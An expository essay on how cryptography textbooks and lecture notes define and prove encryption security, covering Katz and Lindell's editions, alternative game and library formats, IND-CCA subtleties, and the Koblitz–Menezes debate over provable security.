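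Students then have to find a better adversary. One solution is to choose aaa and aab and compare the first and third letters of the ciphertext, which a two-letter key shifts by the same amount. This adversary succeeds with probability $\frac56$. No adversary can do better, because a third of the time the key has three letters, which makes it a one-time pad and leaves the adversary guessing. A student who has done both parts has attacked a scheme within the rules of the definition, and may have found the highest success probability any attack can reach.

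Another exercise tests intuition against the definition of perfect secrecy. An all-zero key in the one-time pad leaves the message unchanged, so someone suggests excluding that key. The scheme would then no longer be perfectly secret, because an eavesdropper who sees a ciphertext knows one message that the sender cannot have sent. With two-bit messages, an adversary that chooses 00 and 11 succeeds two-thirds of the time in guessing which was encrypted. With 128-bit messages, its advantage shrinks to about $2^{-129}$, so excluding the key does no practical harm.

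Students also have to judge definitions. One exercise extends perfect secrecy to two messages encrypted under the same key, and students must prove that no scheme satisfies it. The reason is that a pair of identical ciphertexts can occur, and it shows that the two messages were the same. The exercise then restricts the definition to pairs of different messages, and students must find a scheme that works. (A secret random table that assigns a different ciphertext to each message will do, though it is far too large to use.)

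Kuhn thought students learn what a term means more from problems than from the definition in the book. Katz and Lindell print the definition first and in full, so students can consult it at any time. But the definition doesn't specify which two messages to choose, and students must learn that by practice.

### Deciding whether a definition is right

A proof can't show that a definition captures what people want. Katz and Lindell compare the difficulty with one that Alan Turing faced when he proved that computers cannot solve certain problems. He needed a mathematical definition of computation, and he admitted that any argument for such a definition must rest partly on intuition. They borrow the three kinds of argument he used:

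- intuition: the definition should imply the properties that people expect
- equivalence: it should be equivalent to, or stronger than, a definition that is older, more familiar or more natural
- known attacks: it should rule out the attacks that people have already seen

They add the test of time, which they consider perhaps the most important, meaning years of scrutiny by researchers and practitioners.

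Indistinguishability against an eavesdropper is equivalent to semantic security, which supports it as a definition, but it does not cover some known attacks. The one-time pad meets it, yet an eavesdropper who sees two messages encrypted with the same pad can find exactly where they differ. American and British codebreakers read Soviet messages for decades because the senders had reused parts of their pads. That failure is a reason to move on to the chosen-plaintext definition. Katz and Lindell treat intuition as only a minimum requirement, since the students' first answers were all intuitive but too weak.

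Their main example of a definition that missed a real attack concerns smart cards. People had proved certain encryption schemes secure and then put them on cards. An attacker who measured changes in a card's power consumption during encryption could work out the key. The proof was correct and the scheme met the definition, but the definition didn't include power consumption among the things the adversary could see.

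Making no assumptions about the adversary's strategy doesn't protect against attacks that measure power consumption. The rule covers every way of using the information the definition allows, but someone still has to decide what that information is. Checking the definition against intuition, equivalent definitions and known attacks would not have exposed the gap either, unless someone had already thought of measuring power consumption. Only time could have exposed it, which doesn't help someone who has to choose a scheme today.

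Katz and Lindell argue that definitions are still useful despite the example. The scheme may still be suitable for a computer whose power consumption nobody can monitor. Cryptographers can add power measurements to the definition, or engineers can build cards that don't leak. "With a definition you at least know where you stand", they write, whereas without one it isn't clear what went wrong. This is a reasonable defense of definitions as a way to locate a failure. It is weaker than their claim in the preface that proofs turned cryptography "from an art to a science", although they add there, in parentheses, that a definition may fail to model real concerns.

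### Editions

Katz and Lindell set out to make the second edition, published in 2014, more practical. They dropped the algorithms course as a formal prerequisite and added attacks on real implementations, including padding-oracle attacks, in which an attacker decrypts messages by watching how a server reacts to altered ciphertexts. They also moved the random-oracle model from the last chapter to the fifth, "after much deliberation". Proofs in this model treat a hash function, which condenses data to a short string, as a random function that everyone can query. Many standardized public-key schemes have been proven secure only in this model. The move let Katz and Lindell teach those schemes in the main chapters instead of giving them what they called "second-class status" at the end.

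In the third edition, published in 2020, Katz and Lindell moved chosen-ciphertext security from the end of the private-key encryption chapter into a separate chapter with authenticated encryption, which protects a message against both reading and tampering. They also added a chapter on quantum computers and updated the coverage of internet protocols.

All three editions keep the three principles and present the eavesdropping, chosen-plaintext and chosen-ciphertext definitions in that order. The Goldwasser–Micali scheme, the first to meet a modern definition of secure encryption, moved from chapter 11 in the first edition to chapter 13 in the second and chapter 15 in the third, always in a starred section.

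The 2025 version of Katz and Lindell's textbook appears to be a revision of the third edition, although some booksellers list it as a fourth. The publisher calls it a revised third edition. The German bookseller Sack lists it as "Fourth Edition", while Barnes & Noble, under the same ISBN, gives the title as "Revised Third Edition" but records it as the fourth. Its fifteen chapters cover the same subjects in the same order as in 2020, though the chapter on quantum computers now has "Quantum-Secure" in its title instead of "Post-Quantum". The additions that Apple's bookshop advertises, such as the ChaCha20 cipher and the quantum chapter, were already in the 2020 version. In October 2025, Katz and Lindell's web page for the book, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography (3rd edition)*, still presented the third edition as the current one.

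Lindell's copy of the book's web page lists about eighty institutions where he and Katz know of a course that uses the book, including Berkeley, Cambridge, Tel Aviv and Tsinghua. They ask teachers to write in if they adopt it, so the list may be incomplete, and it may include courses that have since switched textbooks. The publisher advertises the book as "the most relied-upon textbook in the field", but there is better evidence that it is widely used than that it is the most used.

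## Later textbooks and the definitions on which they still differ

Teachers kept writing their own texts after Katz and Lindell's book came out in 2007, and most put them online for free. Rafael Pass and abhi shelat wrote *A Course in Cryptography* (Pass, 2010) for an upper-level undergraduate course. The current version, dated January 2010, has 204 pages. Like Goldreich, they start from computational hardness and build encryption on it, but their treatment is much shorter.

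Boaz Barak asked his Harvard students to read his notes before each class so that he could spend class time on intuitions and questions (Barak, 2016, *Teaching cryptography*). He listed the first two chapters of Katz and Lindell as optional reading. He was still using his own notes when he taught the cryptography course in autumn 2021. The current version appears to be *An Intensive Introduction to Cryptography* (Barak, 2021), which he compiled that November and which runs to about 400 pages.

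Dan Boneh and Victor Shoup write for graduate students who want to analyze practical systems. They posted version 0.1 of their book in January 2008, and version 0.6, *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2023), was still the latest in March 2025. Mike Rosulek of Oregon State University writes for undergraduates. His free draft, *The Joy of Cryptography* (Rosulek, 2021), had 286 pages. He then rewrote it from scratch, and MIT Press published the 704-page version in January 2026.

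### Chosen-plaintext security in three formats

In Katz and Lindell's experiment, described in the previous section, the adversary can use an encryption oracle and has to guess which of its two messages the challenger randomly chose to encrypt.

Boneh and Shoup use an attack game that comes in two versions, numbered $b = 0$ and $b = 1$:

1. The challenger generates a key $k$.
2. The adversary submits pairs of messages of equal length, as many as it likes. For each pair $(m_0, m_1)$, the challenger returns $\mathrm{Enc}_k(m_b)$.
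3. The adversary outputs 0 or 1.

There is no coin, and the challenger encrypts the left message every time in one version and the right message every time in the other. (An adversary that just wants an encryption of $m$ can submit the pair $(m, m)$.) If $W_b$ is the event that the adversary outputs 1 in version $b$, its advantage is

$$\mathrm{CPAadv}[A, \mathcal{E}] = \left|\Pr[W_0] - \Pr[W_1]\right|,$$

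and the scheme $\mathcal{E}$ is secure if this number is negligible for every efficient $A$.

Rosulek writes the same two versions as short programs, which he calls libraries:

```
Left library                    Right library

k = KeyGen()                    k = KeyGen()

eavesdrop(mL, mR):              eavesdrop(mL, mR):
    return Enc(k, mL)               return Enc(k, mR)
```

The adversary is a third program that can call `eavesdrop` but can't access the library's internals. The scheme is secure if no efficient program behaves noticeably differently when linked to the right library instead of the left. Rosulek calls two libraries interchangeable if no calling program, however slow, can tell them apart at all, and indistinguishable if efficient programs can do so only with negligible advantage.

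A scheme that is secure in one of these formats is secure in the other two, but the numbers used to measure an adversary's success differ. For example, an adversary that guesses a coin correctly 55 percent of the time might output 1 in 55 percent of runs when the coin is 1 and in 45 percent when it is 0. Its success probability exceeds 1/2 by 0.05, while its probabilities of outputting 1 differ by 0.10. Teachers call both quantities the "advantage". An adversary that always wins has advantage 1/2 in 2021 lecture notes from the University of Chicago, but would have advantage 1 in 2006 slides from Georgia Tech, which credit Bellare and Rogaway.

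A larger gap is in the number of challenges. Katz and Lindell's adversary gets one challenge ciphertext, whereas every query in Boneh and Shoup's attack game is a challenge. A hybrid argument connects the two formats by switching one query at a time from the left message to the right, but it divides the advantage by the number of queries. If an adversary has advantage $2^{-40}$ in the attack game after $2^{20}$ queries, the argument guarantees only an adversary that wins Katz and Lindell's experiment with probability $1/2 + 2^{-61}$.

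Katz and Lindell's format suits exercises like the one on the Vigenère cipher, since students can play the adversary and calculate how often they win. It also resembles a real attack. Teachers don't seem to feel obliged to pick one format, though. In *Lecture 8* of an MIT security course, Corrigan-Gibbs and Zeldovich (2023) presented chosen-plaintext security in terms of an adversary trying to tell "world 0" from "world 1", while notes for the same course define chosen-ciphertext security in terms of an adversary trying to guess a coin flip.

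### Proofs by a sequence of games

The attack game and the libraries are more convenient for long proofs. The previous section went through Katz and Lindell's proof for the scheme that encrypts $m$ as $(r, F_k(r) \oplus m)$, where $r$ is a random string and $F$ a pseudorandom function. In the other formats, a proof starts from the left version and changes it step by step until it has become the right version:

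- Game 0: the challenger encrypts the left message of every pair.
- Game 1: it uses a truly random function $f$ in place of $F_k$.
- Game 2: it uses a fresh random string for every query in place of $f(r)$.
- Game 3: it encrypts the right messages instead of the left ones.
- Game 4: it goes back to $f(r)$.
- Game 5: it goes back to $F_k$, which makes this the right version.

Let $p_j$ be the probability that the adversary outputs 1 in game $j$. The step from game 0 to game 1 changes this probability by at most the advantage that some efficient algorithm has in telling $F_k$ from a random function. The next step makes a difference only if the challenger happens to pick the same $r$ twice. With $Q$ queries, there are fewer than $Q^2/2$ pairs of queries, and each pair collides with probability $2^{-n}$, so the change is at most $Q^2/2^{n+1}$. Going from game 2 to game 3 changes nothing, because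 every message now has its own one-time pad. The last two steps undo the first two at the same cost. In total,

$$|p_0 - p_5| \le \frac{Q^2}{2^n} + 2\,\mathrm{PRFadv},$$

where PRFadv is the larger of the two advantages against $F$.

For $n = 128$ and $Q = 2^{40}$, the first term is $2^{-48}$. The corresponding term in Katz and Lindell's version was $2^{-88}$, because only the $r$ used in the one challenge had to differ from the others. Both proofs are correct and concern the same scheme.

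Shoup explained this method in a 2004 tutorial, *Sequences of Games*, before any of these books came out. In the preface to *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, he and Boneh promise a "unified framework for doing cryptographic proofs" that readers can apply to constructions the book doesn't cover. Each step of such a proof needs its own short justification, and the losses from the steps add up to a bound that an engineer can use.

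Rosulek turns each step into an edit. To get from game 0 to game 1, a student moves the line that computes $F_k(r)$ into a separate library, swaps that library for one that returns random values, and pastes the code back in. Anyone who can read a ten-line program can check that the first and last edits don't change the program's behavior, and the assumption about $F$ justifies the swap. Rosulek focuses on "the logic of composition" because he thinks his readers are much more likely to combine existing building blocks than to design new ones. *The Joy of Cryptography* (MIT Press, 2026) says that a small amount of programming experience is enough. However, a chain of libraries described only as "indistinguishable" doesn't show how large the total error is, so the reader would have to work out $Q^2/2^n$ separately.

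### Teaching simulation

Game-based definitions work well for encryption but less well for protocols in which the parties compute something together. The usual definition for these protocols compares them with an ideal setting. Katz and Lindell left secure computation out of their textbook, but Lindell wrote a tutorial on the missing technique, simulation. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2016) also appeared as a chapter in a 2017 book, and he last revised it in April 2021. He says many newcomers find it difficult to write a simulator, but he assumes that readers already know something about encryption, zero-knowledge and secure computation.

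One of Lindell's examples is a coin toss between two people who don't trust each other. Alice commits to a random bit, Bob replies with a bit of his own, and Alice opens her commitment. The result is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. In the ideal setting, a trusted person tosses the coin and announces the result. To prove that a cheating Bob can't influence the outcome, we need a simulator that receives the trusted person's result, say 1, and produces a conversation with Bob's program that ends in 1. The simulator commits to a random bit and waits for Bob's reply. It opens the commitment if the two bits differ, and otherwise restarts Bob's program and tries again, as the simulator for Goldreich's coloring proof did with the verifier. This takes two attempts on average.

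The tutorial had 333 citations in Scopus by May 2026. That is a lot for teaching material, though many must have come from researchers who needed a reference for a standard technique.

### When the adversary may not decrypt

The chosen-plaintext formats lead to equivalent definitions. With chosen-ciphertext attacks, small changes in wording can produce definitions that are not equivalent.

The scheme from the last proof shows why the extra protection matters. In the four-bit example, the message 1100 was encrypted as (0110, 0111). An adversary that receives this ciphertext as its challenge can flip every bit of the second part and ask for the decryption of (0110, 1000). It gets 0011 and flips the bits back to recover 1100. This adversary always wins, even though the scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks. The University of Chicago notes use the same scheme as a warning to students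 that resisting chosen-ciphertext attacks is considerably harder.

The adversary has to flip bits because it may not ask for a decryption of the challenge itself. If it could, no scheme would meet the definition, as Rosulek points out in a text reprinted in LibreTexts' *Defining CCA Security*. Every definition therefore needs a rule against this query, but the wording varies. MIT OpenCourseWare notes from 2003 restrict the queries that the adversary makes after it receives the challenge. Slides from Wellesley College follow Katz and Lindell in allowing decryption queries before and after the challenge, except on the challenge itself. At UT Austin in 2025, the rule was an "admissibility" criterion, and the definition considered only adversaries that met it. Rosulek builds the rule into the code of the library, which records challenge ciphertexts and does not decrypt them.

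In *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA* (2009), Mihir Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz compared definitions of indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack (IND-CCA), which forbid the adversary from asking for the decryption of the challenge ciphertext. The rule can cover only queries made after the challenge, or also earlier queries that turn out to match it. A definition can also either exclude every adversary that might break the rule or let it play and count a violation as a loss. These two choices give four definitions, and Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz showed that they are not all equivalent for public-key encryption.

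An earlier query can matter only if the adversary decrypts the challenge before it exists, which a contrived scheme makes possible. The construction starts with a public-key scheme that is secure under all four definitions. The receiver also picks a secret random message $s$ and publishes $f(s)$, where $f$ is a one-way function that never maps two messages to the same value. Senders can then recognize $s$ if they happen to encrypt it, but they can't work it out from $f(s)$. They always encrypt $s$ as a string of zeros, which is not the ciphertext of any other message, and encrypt all other messages as before.

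An adversary can ask for a decryption of the zeros, which gives it $s$. It then submits $s$ and another message as its pair, and it can recognize the ciphertext of $s$. If the rule covers only later queries, the adversary has followed it and wins every time, so the scheme is insecure. If the rule also covers earlier queries, the adversary has broken it whenever the challenger encrypts $s$. It can then win only when the challenger encrypts the other message, which happens half the time, so it does no better than guessing and the scheme is secure.

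A small change to the scheme shows the difference between excluding adversaries that might break the wider rule and counting a violation as a loss. Suppose the sender transmits the zeros instead of $s$ with probability $2^{-n}$, and otherwise transmits $s$ unencrypted. If a violation counts as a loss, the attack now almost always succeeds. But a definition that considers only adversaries certain never to break the rule excludes this one, because of the $2^{-n}$ chance that it will. The scheme is therefore still secure under that definition, the weakest of the four.

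If the rule covers only queries made after the challenge, exclusion and a loss give equivalent definitions, because the adversary already has the challenge and can check each query against it. Both definitions are stronger than the other two. Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz also found that all four are equivalent for key encapsulation, where the encryption algorithm picks a random key to send and the adversary doesn't choose any messages. This fits the example, in which the forbidden query helped the adversary only in choosing a message.

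Nobody would deploy the scheme with the zeros, so the weaker wordings probably haven't put anyone's data at risk. But researchers build on one another's theorems, and a theorem that assumes the strongest wording can fail for a scheme proved secure under the weakest, even if neither paper contains an error.

### Messages fixed in advance

In *Notes for Lecture 8*, written for a Berkeley course, Luca Trevisan (2009) proves that encrypting a message with a scheme that resists chosen-plaintext attacks, then attaching an authentication tag to the ciphertext, gives security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. The receiver checks the tag first and returns an error if it is wrong. Decryption queries become useless because the adversary already knows the answer for any ciphertext it got from the encryption oracle, and any other ciphertext will almost certainly have a bad tag.

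The proof uses four games. In the first, the adversary sees an encryption of $M_1$ and has both oracles. The second replaces the decryption oracle with one that always returns an error, the third replaces $M_1$ with $M_2$, and the fourth restores the real decryption oracle. An adversary that distinguishes the first game from the last with advantage greater than $3\varepsilon$ must detect one of the three changes with advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. Detecting the change of message would break the original encryption scheme. Detecting a change of oracle requires submitting a new ciphertext with a valid tag, which is a forgery. The adversary makes at most $t$ decryption queries, so a forger who runs it and guesses which query contains the forgery succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon/t$. For $t = 2^{80}$ and $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$, the probability of forging a tag must therefore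 be at most $2^{-120}$.

Trevisan fixes $M_1$ and $M_2$ before the key is generated, whereas Katz and Lindell let the adversary choose the messages after using its oracles. Trevisan's version is easier to use, because proofs don't need a stage where the adversary picks messages, but it is also weaker. Suppose the private key includes a random $n$-bit message $s$, and every ciphertext contains $s$ in the clear, an ordinary encryption of the message, and an extra bit that is 1 only if the message is $s$. For two messages fixed in advance, the extra bit is 0 both times except with probability at most $2 \cdot 2^{-n}$, so the scheme meets Trevisan's definition. Under Katz and Lindell's, the adversary can read $s$ from a ciphertext its oracle returns, choose $s$ and another message, and use the extra bit to tell which one was encrypted.

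Adding a tag to this scheme makes it secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks by Trevisan's theorem, but the tagged scheme fails Katz and Lindell's definition. This is a minor drawback for a teacher who has only one lecture, because natural schemes don't behave this way and essentially the same proof works if the adversary chooses the messages in both the assumption and the conclusion. But a student who learned the definition from these notes and later relied on it for a new scheme could prove less than they thought.

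### What teachers assigned

Differences between textbooks matter more if students learn from textbooks, and reading lists give some evidence of whether they do. In 2005, the MIT reading list mentioned earlier still directed students to original papers, including the 1984 one. Four years later, Trevisan wrote on the Berkeley course page *CS 276* (Trevisan, 2009), "At long last, there is a very good introductory textbook". The description fits Katz and Lindell's book, then two years old. Trevisan called Goldreich's two volumes the "ultimate reference", but the main reading was lecture notes, and each student wrote up one lecture for 20 percent of the grade.

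Trevisan's schedule looks more like Katz and Lindell's than Goldreich's. He defined secure encryption in the second lecture and didn't reach one-way functions until the eleventh. In 2014, an MIT course on network and computer security assigned chapters of Katz and Lindell, according to its *Lecture Notes and Readings*. By then, students at these universities could learn the definitions from a published textbook instead of the 1984 paper.

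Teachers still wrote their own notes. In September 2025, Kalai taught chosen-ciphertext security at MIT from her notes, *Lecture 8* (2025), which carry a warning that they are a rough draft and might contain bugs. Columbia students had a required textbook that autumn, but according to Columbia University's *W4261 Introduction to Cryptography* (2025), the lectures don't match it exactly and sometimes go beyond it. In 2019, SebastianElvis started *crypto-lecture-notes*, a public list of free course material that puts Katz and Lindell first among the books and also includes Pass and shelat, Boneh and Shoup, and Barak.

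A handful of reading lists can show that teachers at a few well-known universities adopted Katz and Lindell within several years of publication while still using other texts, but not what share of all courses did so. The lists come mostly from American research universities that leave old course pages online. The MIT courses of 2005 and 2014 had different subjects, so the change between their lists may be weak evidence of changing tastes. The lists also don't show which version of a definition the lecturer taught. One teacher who assigned Katz and Lindell, Goldreich, and Trevisan in autumn 2011 warned under the heading *Readings* that some of the notation, conventions and definitions might differ slightly from those in the lectures.

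## The dispute over provable security as taught doctrine, since 2004

The textbooks word their definitions differently, but they all teach students to define security, state an assumption and prove a reduction. In July 2004 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes questioned this approach in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They argued that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics is "of limited relevance" to cryptography and often makes papers confusing and misleading. Koblitz had invented elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, at the same time as Victor Miller, and Menezes had co-written the *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*.

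Koblitz and Menezes wrote critiques of provable security for fifteen years, then surveyed them in a long review, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019). They cite Goldreich, Katz and Lindell as crediting rigorous proof with transforming cryptography "from an art to a science". They say this view has dominated the most prestigious conferences for years, and that anyone who proposes a protocol without a proof should therefore expect rejection.

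Part of Koblitz and Menezes's complaint is about the word "proof", which they would replace with "argument". They say outsiders take "proof" to mean certainty and don't expect to have to read or question one themselves. Engineers may therefore stop examining a protocol once someone has proved it secure, without realizing that the proof depends on assumptions and a simplified model.

The review also lists ten important protocols whose published security proofs contained errors. Seven of those proofs had appeared at the two leading conferences, Crypto and Eurocrypt. An error in the proof for OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA, went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame conference deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read.

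### A loose reduction in numbers

A correct proof can also guarantee very little. In the full-domain-hash signature scheme, the signer hashes a message $m$ to a number $h(m)$ below the RSA modulus $N$, then uses the secret key to find the signature $s$ for which $s^e$ leaves the remainder $h(m)$. Bellare and Rogaway proved, treating the hash as a random function, that forging signatures is hard if RSA is hard to reverse. Their reduction receives a number $y$ and has to find its $e$-th root. It runs a forger and supplies the hash values the forger asks for:

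1. It picks one of the forger's hash requests at random and answers it with $y$.
2. For every other message it picks a random $x$ and answers with $x^e$. The forger sees a random number, while the reduction knows that $x$ is the valid signature and can supply it on request.
3. If the forger produces a signature on the message whose hash is $y$, that signature is the root.

If the forger makes $q_h$ hash requests, it picks the right message about once in $q_h$ runs. A forger that takes time $t$ can therefore be used to invert RSA in time about $t \cdot q_h$.

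Suppose $N$ is long enough that reversing RSA takes $2^{112}$ steps. The forger can compute hashes on its own computers, so $q_h$ can be nearly as large as $t$. The theorem then guarantees only that $t^2$ is at least $2^{112}$, so $t$ is at least $2^{56}$. A thousand computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would take 20 hours to do $2^{56}$ steps.

Jean-Sébastien Coron later reduced the loss to $q_s$, the number of signatures the forger obtains from the signer. His reduction hides $y$ in many of the answers, as $y \cdot r^e$ for random values of $r$, and divides the forged signature by $r$. The signer controls $q_s$, and if it is $2^{30}$, the theorem guarantees $2^{82}$ steps, or about 150,000 years on the same thousand computers. In *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited* (2018), Kakvi and Kiltz still describe a loss of $q_s$ as the best known from the ordinary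 RSA assumption.

Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang showed that a small change to the scheme removes nearly all of the loss. The signer adds one random bit to each message before hashing, always the same bit for the same message. Each message then has two possible hash values, and the reduction can prepare a signature for one and hide $y$ in the other. The forger can't tell which is which, so its forgery is useful half the time and the guarantee rises to $2^{111}$. Bernstein (2008) extended the idea to a relative of Rabin's scheme.

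According to Bernstein, Koblitz and Menezes conjectured in 2004 that forging without the extra bit is no easier than reversing RSA, at least for attacks that treat the hash as random. They didn't believe that leaving out the bit could make forgery $2^{29}$ times easier, even though the two guarantees, taken at face value, suggest this.

But some gaps do matter. MQDSS, a signature scheme submitted to an American standards competition, had only an asymptotic proof, and its designers chose parameters meant to make forging a signature take $2^{128}$ steps. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha described a forgery that took $2^{95}$. Koblitz and Menezes report a gap of $2^{504}$ for one set of parameters in lattice-based cryptography, a leading candidate to replace RSA. With that gap, even a one-step attack would contradict the underlying assumption only if the problem assumed to be hard took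 more than $2^{504}$ steps to solve.

They advise assuming the worst about a large gap until someone rules it out. They accept a convincing informal argument as enough to do so, which is how they can trust full-domain hash, but then somebody has to judge which informal arguments are convincing.

### Attacks that the definitions left out

Katz and Lindell had described smart cards that leaked keys through their power consumption. Koblitz and Menezes gave many more cases in which an attacker did something the security model didn't include.

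One case concerns Lindell's own 2009 proof that a Bluetooth pairing protocol is secure. When two devices pair, they exchange points on an elliptic curve, each with an $x$ and a $y$ coordinate, and derive a shared key. Each device then displays a six-digit number computed from the exchange, and the owner checks that the numbers match. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke the protocol. The six digits depended only on the $x$ coordinates, so an attacker sitting between the devices could change both $y$ coordinates to 0 without affecting the display. If both devices had picked even secret numbers, which happens a quarter of the time, they would agree on the key 0. Lindell had treated each point as a single object and computed the six digits from the whole point, so in his version of the protocol the displays would almost certainly have differed.

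Attacks on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, repeatedly exploited details that security proofs had left out or assumed away. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the protocol's way of combining encryption and authentication was secure, but his model omitted the padding that fills up the last block of a message. Two years later other researchers published an attack that used the padding. The designers changed the protocol, and a 2011 paper proved the revised version secure on the condition that a receiver never reveals why it rejected a ciphertext. In 2013 researchers showed that an attacker could infer the reason from tiny differences in timing. Krawczyk's readers had more cause for complaint than those of the 2011 paper, because he had assured them that current implementations were safe, while the 2011 paper had warned of this limitation.

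A definition can also become outdated. The standard definition of security for digital signatures, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge Alice's signature, but it doesn't stop Bob from constructing his own key under which Alice's existing signature is also valid. That hardly mattered when people thought of digital signatures as a replacement for ink, but in an online lottery Bob could use such a key to claim Alice's winnings. In 2015 a researcher found, in time for a fix, that such an attack worked on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites.

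### The replies

Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) called the claims of Koblitz and Menezes's 2004 paper "utterly wrong" and said this should be obvious. The title compares the two critics to post-modernists. Goldreich considers both groups reactionary, but he finds some insights in post-modernism and none in the 2004 paper.

He starts from his textbook's point that an attacker looks for whatever the designer did not expect. A designer's intuition that a step is safe is therefore poor evidence, because "the intuition that really counts is the one of the adversary".

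He then objects to how Koblitz and Menezes use other people's theorems. They slightly change a scheme that someone has proved secure, then infer that the new scheme must be secure because the difference looks unimportant. He asks how they can know that omitting a bit doesn't matter when the only known proof depends on that bit. Problems that look alike can differ enormously in difficulty. For example, factoring whole numbers appears to be hard even though factoring polynomials is easy. He adds in a footnote that he wouldn't mind if they conjectured that the changed scheme was secure. They did call it a conjecture for full-domain hash, at least in Bernstein's account, so the two sides are closer on that example than their tone suggests.

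Goldreich also says they misunderstand what changed in the 1980s. Cryptographers had proved schemes secure before then, but often under definitions that were too weak, such as the one that protects only the key. When attackers broke those schemes, people blamed the proof, although the definition was at fault. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks proofs are useless, but it is less helpful against the Bluetooth and TLS cases, where people who knew the modern definitions still proved a theorem about the wrong object. Goldreich doesn't discuss attacks that use timing or error messages.

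Koblitz and Menezes also disagree with Goldreich about artificial counterexamples, such as a scheme designed to be insecure in spite of a proof. They find these counterexamples reassuring because they suggest that researchers looked for natural ones and found none. Goldreich replies that the researchers may not have looked, and gives himself as an example. He adds that what seems artificial can later turn up in practice, as chosen-ciphertext attacks did. He also says that errors in proofs are a reason to check proofs more carefully.

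In September 2007 Koblitz brought the argument to a wider audience in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Luca Trevisan replied on his blog with *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, whose title alludes to the attacks on a candidate's war record in the 2004 American election. Like Katz and Lindell, he argued that nobody can test a protocol against unknown attacks, and that only a formal analysis can cover them all within a stated model. He also thought many security researchers hadn't absorbed the new definitions, "possibly for lack of accessible expositions". He recalled a paper on electronic voting that listed at least seven separate requirements and still missed some, whereas a comparison with an ideal secret ballot would have covered them all.

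Krawczyk, whose work Koblitz had criticized, wrote a letter to the *Notices*, as did Goldreich, Boaz Barak and Katz. Trevisan, Goldreich, Barak and Katz all wrote textbooks or lecture notes that taught the framework. They had a stake in the framework they were defending, but they were also among the people best placed to judge it.

### What each side concedes

Trevisan wrote that Koblitz wanted to do away with proofs. Koblitz and Menezes deny being against proofs. They grant in the review that proofs force authors to be precise and exclude whole classes of attack, and that a failed reduction can reveal a weak point. But they want to abolish the terms "proof of security" and "provable security". Goldreich also dislikes "provable security", though for a different reason. He says that a security claim nobody can establish is a conjecture, so the word "provable" adds nothing.

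Goldreich and Trevisan both accept that published proofs contain mistakes, and Trevisan accepts that real attacks can fall outside the standard models. Goldreich also says some people have made a "fetish" of polynomial time and wrongly think the theory can't deal with actual amounts of computation. He partly excuses them, conceding that most textbooks use the convention without hinting at an alternative.

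The random-oracle model treats a hash function as a random function. Goldreich, who defends provable security, thinks the model has done more harm than good and would abolish it. Although Koblitz and Menezes criticize provable security, they defend the model, because after more than two decades its only known failures involve contrived protocols. When Katz and Lindell moved the model from the end of their book to the fifth chapter in 2014, they took a position closer to that of Koblitz and Menezes, their critics, than to Goldreich's.

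Katz commented in 2010 on a post by Richard Lipton, who had discovered the leak in the first mental-poker protocol. "Koblitz does have some valid points", Katz wrote, "if only he would express them in a more constructive way." He said that cryptographers who care about practice regard proofs as an essential first step and already know their limits. Lipton, in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), thought the main weakness was deciding which attacks to include. He recalled a 1976 talk about a large project to prove an operating system secure. The speaker wrote his definition of security on the board, and Lipton showed him that every possible system satisfied it.

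Koblitz and Menezes describe their campaign in Kuhn's terms, and the website where they collect their papers opens with his *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In *Another Look at Provable Security*, they write that historians since Kuhn's book have seen challenges to reigning paradigms as essential to scientific progress, and they list dominating program committees among the ways of suppressing other views. This is an odd use of Kuhn, who held that normal science takes its paradigm for granted and that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it. But Koblitz and Menezes recommend good engineering and attacking ciphers, both of which the field was already doing. Koblitz had once written sarcastically about people who see science as an arbitrary series of paradigm shifts, and a review has to explain that he was joking.

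### Advice that nobody could find

The technical dispute that matters most for textbooks is about what counts as an adversary. Goldreich's adversaries are non-uniform, meaning they are circuits that may contain, for each key length, built-in information that no one could find. His proof that indistinguishability implies semantic security relies on this, because it shows that a suitable message exists without showing how to find it.

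Concrete definitions allow the same thing less visibly, because the advantage $\mathrm{Adv}_F(t, q)$ is a maximum over all programs that take at most $t$ steps, including those with a helpful string written into them. The definition limits the time needed to run the program, but not the time needed to find it.

Goldwasser and Bellare told MIT students in their lecture notes that the non-uniform adversary is stronger, so proving security against it is a better result. Koblitz and Menezes answer that the theorem covers more attackers but also has to assume that the underlying problem is hard for programs with advice nobody can find, so neither version of the theorem implies the other. People believe factoring is hard because many have tried to do it and failed, but all of them had to find their own methods. Their failure is little evidence that factoring is hard for programs that nobody could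 write.

Their main example is HMAC, a popular way to authenticate messages with a hash function. In 2006 Bellare proved that a close relative of HMAC behaves like a random function if the compression function inside the hash does. To interpret the theorem in practice, he assumed that the best general attack on the compression function was to guess its $c$-bit key, and concluded that the scheme was safe up to about $2^{c/2}/r$ queries for messages of $r$ blocks. For the hash function SHA-1, with $c = 160$ and $r = 2^{20}$, that is $2^{60}$ queries.

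His reduction used a pair of messages that nobody knows how to find, so he also had to consider attacks on the compression function that use unfindable information. Some of these do far better than guessing the key. For example, in a small version with 16-bit keys, the fifth output bit for a fixed input will be 1 for about half of the 65,536 keys, but as with coin tosses, the count will typically be off by about 128. An adversary that knows an input for which there are 128 too many 1s can ask for the output on that input and guess that it came from the compression function if the fifth bit is 1. Its advantage in distinguishing the compression function from a random function is $128/65{,}536$, or 1 in 512, whereas one guess at the key gives it only about 1 in 65,536.

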